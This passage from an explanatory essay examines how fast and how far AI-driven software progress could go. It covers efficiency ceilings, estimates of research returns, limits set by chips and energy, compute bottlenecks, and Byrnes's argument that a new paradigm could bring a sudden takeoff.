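r = r_start × (OOMs left ÷ OOMs at the start)

If r starts at 2, it reaches 1 halfway to the ceiling. Progress is fastest slightly before that, because the fall in r also slows growth. Times are again multiples of the first doubling time:

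| | Ceiling of 2 OOMs | Ceiling of 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software when progress is fastest | 3.7-fold | 370,000-fold |
| Top rate of progress, compared with the start | 1.2 times | 36 times |
| Time to cover half of the OOMs | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Time to cover three-quarters of the OOMs | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The height of the ceiling determines when the acceleration ends and how fast progress gets. Under the low ceiling, growth never gets more than 23% faster than it was at the start, so there is hardly an explosion. A lower ceiling also means that r has to start higher for progress to accelerate at all. It has to start above about 1.3 with 2 orders of magnitude to go, but only above 1.04 with 12.

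Under this rule, progress is extremely slow near the ceiling. With the high ceiling, software takes 5.9 times as long to gain its first 9 OOMs as it takes to double the first time. Reaching 10 OOMs takes about 35 times as long as the first doubling, and reaching 11 takes more than 30,000 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, a physical limit of 12 OOMs would work in practice like a limit of about 10, because reaching 11 would take more than 2,500 years.

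These results depend on r falling in a straight line, which is assumed only for convenience. If r stayed near 2 until software was almost at the limit, the table for constant r would be more accurate. Eth and Davidson say that nobody knows how quickly r would fall.

### How forecasters choose the ceiling

Eth and Davidson argue that the ceiling probably isn't just above the first AI that can do all AI research, though they don't estimate how high it is. Humans are presumably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science, not the most intelligent possible, and such an AI would probably take far more computation to train than a brain uses while growing up. These are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling is at the human level, but they don't show whether it is 2 or 12 orders of magnitude higher. Eth and Davidson also point out that the sooner AI takes over the research, the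 more headroom will be left, which makes an explosion more likely.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) does use a number, and is the source of Forethought's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the efficiency of the brain. In the discussion under the essay, a co-author said such estimates came from asking various people how software might surpass the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then reviewing the answers. The co-author called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a critic could fairly ask for a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also put more weight on low ceilings and therefore, if returns are falling, on no explosion.

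*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, centers on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its simulations, once AI has made human researchers obsolete, the AIs improve until they level off at "the limits of intelligence". The group separately asked whether better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. With the median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter.

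For that question the group ignored the limits of intelligence, reasoning that they slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference to how long it takes to reach superintelligence. This makes sense because the group's definition of superintelligence is a fixed target, and a ceiling far above a fixed target has little effect on the time needed to reach it. To meet the definition, an AI must exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task, by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. In the example with falling returns, a tenfold gain takes 2.3 times the first doubling time with no ceiling, 2.4 times under a ceiling of 12 OOMs, and 3.2 times under a ceiling of 2 OOMs. Ignoring the limits is therefore safe only if the ceiling is well above the target, which is an assumption of the model.

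METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the same model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, a gain of 3 to 7 OOMs. Most of these runs would be impossible if the ceiling were 2 OOMs above present software, but if it were 12 OOMs above, most would still be far below it in 2035. A forecast of the next decade therefore depends much more on whether the ceiling is 2 or 12 OOMs away than on whether it is 12 or 20.

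### Adding chips and energy

The stock of chips would not really stay fixed. Forethought distinguishes three ways in which AI could improve AI: by writing better software, by designing better chips and by building more of them. It adds up the limits for each combination:

| What AI improves | Sum of the limits in OOMs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip design | 12 + 6 | 18 |
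| Software, chip design and chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 |
| The same, with all the energy the sun gives off | 12 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 32 |

Energy limits how far production can grow. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025 and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all of the sun's output in space would multiply it by another billion.

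The totals are uncertain because the figures behind them are. The figure of 6 OOMs for chips depends on designers getting close to Landauer's bound. If they gain only the 2 OOMs that Forethought expects from the current paradigm, the total for software and chip design falls from 18 OOMs to 14. The software figure is the largest of the first three and the least certain. It comes from comparing a projected model with the human brain.

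The totals also don't measure speed, and the steps with the most room for improvement may be the slowest. Software can spread to every data centre in a day, but a new chip needs a factory and a power supply. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's model, agrees that hardware takes longer but thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year. This is one reason he puts the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model, which leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

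Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but have rarely worked out how long even a very capable AI would take to develop particular technologies. The one public exception it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Binder found that the system could double in size within weeks. At four weeks per doubling, a 3,000-fold increase in energy would take about eleven months. But that timeline assumes the robots already exist, and Forethought's last nine orders of magnitude would require building around the sun, which is a very different engineering problem.

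### Does a fixed stock of chips hold back research?

Since r matters so much, researchers have tried to measure it from the past. They divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
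| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the crudest. The median family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers grew by about 7%. None of the estimates is for language models, though an early Epoch AI analysis suggested that r for those was at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson raised the range to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements to models after training and for new abilities.

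They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all of this progress while their computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers might think of far more experiments than they could run. The lowered range still allows almost any outcome. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant, a hundredfold gain takes about three months at r = 2 and about eight years at r = 0.5.

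In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho corrected the estimates in opposite directions. Some estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. He writes that this correction should raise r several-fold. By the usual definition, it would only about double r, because threefold growth is 1.6 doublings a year and tenfold growth is 3.3. Either increase in r would make an explosion much more likely.

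Ho's other correction could cancel this. The experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs suggest that much of the measured progress may have come from using a few old innovations at ever larger scale. If so, the models count gains from adding chips as gains from research. Suppose a forecaster measures r as 2, but half of the doublings in software efficiency appeared only because training runs grew. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be 1, the dividing line.

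The objection differs from the older worry about experiments, to which Eth and Davidson give several answers. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, and automated researchers could plan experiments better and stop failures early. They could also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But reducing the computation per experiment doesn't help if the gain exists only at a scale the chips can't reach. Such gains are also hard to find with small runs. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

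Ho also sees ways around the bottleneck. Researchers might find an innovation with a scaling slope so much steeper that it brings a large gain even at the present scale, or they might find many small improvements that work at any scale. The argument may not apply to better data at all. If much of past progress came from data, automated researchers could perhaps keep improving software by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho suspects that the large innovations are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Their absence so far is some evidence of this, but it comes from a period with far fewer researchers than a data centre full of AIs would provide.

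On balance, Ho expects a strong bottleneck, but not one strong enough to rule out an explosion. He gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In the simple model with a first doubling of one month, a constant r of only 1.1 would produce that much progress in less than eleven months. Anyone who agrees with his 15% must therefore doubt that r would stay even slightly above 1, or that the first doubling would be that short. In its July 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI was less sceptical, calling very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "quite plausible" and saying the bottlenecks did not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

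### Why a low ceiling could mean a sudden takeoff

In the arguments so far, a low ceiling is a reason to expect less from a takeoff. Cannell, for example, argued that a brain near the limits of efficiency leaves an AI little room for self-improvement. Steven Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Foom & Doom*, which he summarises in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Byrnes expects a new paradigm to replace language models and reach superintelligence suddenly, partly because he thinks researchers soon get close to a method's ceiling. If they do, language models may have little room left for more efficient training, while their successor would quickly get close to a much higher ceiling.

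He expects the successor to differ from language models in two ways that would make the change more abrupt. It would not get its abilities from training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting and improving text. It would also need very little computation to go from random parameters to general intelligence. Researchers could then test a new version quickly, and any large company would already own far more chips than the training required.

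The comparison with the brain suggests how much computing power might be available. A training run of the size the trend implies for the end of 2026 would provide enough computation for about 4,000 human lifetimes of learning, by Forethought's figure. If the run lasted three months, the computation for one lifetime would take about half an hour. Real training would take longer because many learning steps must happen in sequence, but a company could still train many systems at once, each with a lifetime's worth of computation.

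Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes a related suggestion in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He thinks that if automating AI research takes many years, takeoff might then be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips. He adds that the first methods to succeed will probably waste computation, which leaves a lot of room to improve them. Byrnes expects the first successful methods to need little computation, so the two disagree about where the sudden gain would come from, but in both cases a long delay makes the eventual jump larger.

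None of this depends on r staying above 1, because the jump would come from running a much better method on chips that already exist. Byrnes's view of research also implies a limit to the gains after the jump. If researchers reach the ceiling of a method quickly, automated researchers would too, and further software gains would need yet another paradigm. A sudden takeoff of this kind could therefore stop after a few orders of magnitude, although that might be enough for superintelligence.

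The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a successor would get close to its ceiling so fast. Byrnes places this assumption in an old debate about takeoff, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has discussed *Foom & Doom* with him as part of that debate. If the other side is right that every method has a huge number of improvements left to find, a successor would start out crude and improve over years, giving rivals and governments time to react.

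The record of earlier successors gives this side some support. The turbojet and deep networks both started out worse than the methods they later replaced, and researchers are still finding improvements to small transformers. Byrnes can answer that people had to wait for the data and computing power that deep networks needed, and that the successor he envisions would need neither. That answer depends on properties of a method that nobody has built. Byrnes doesn't regard the history of language models as very strong evidence for either side.
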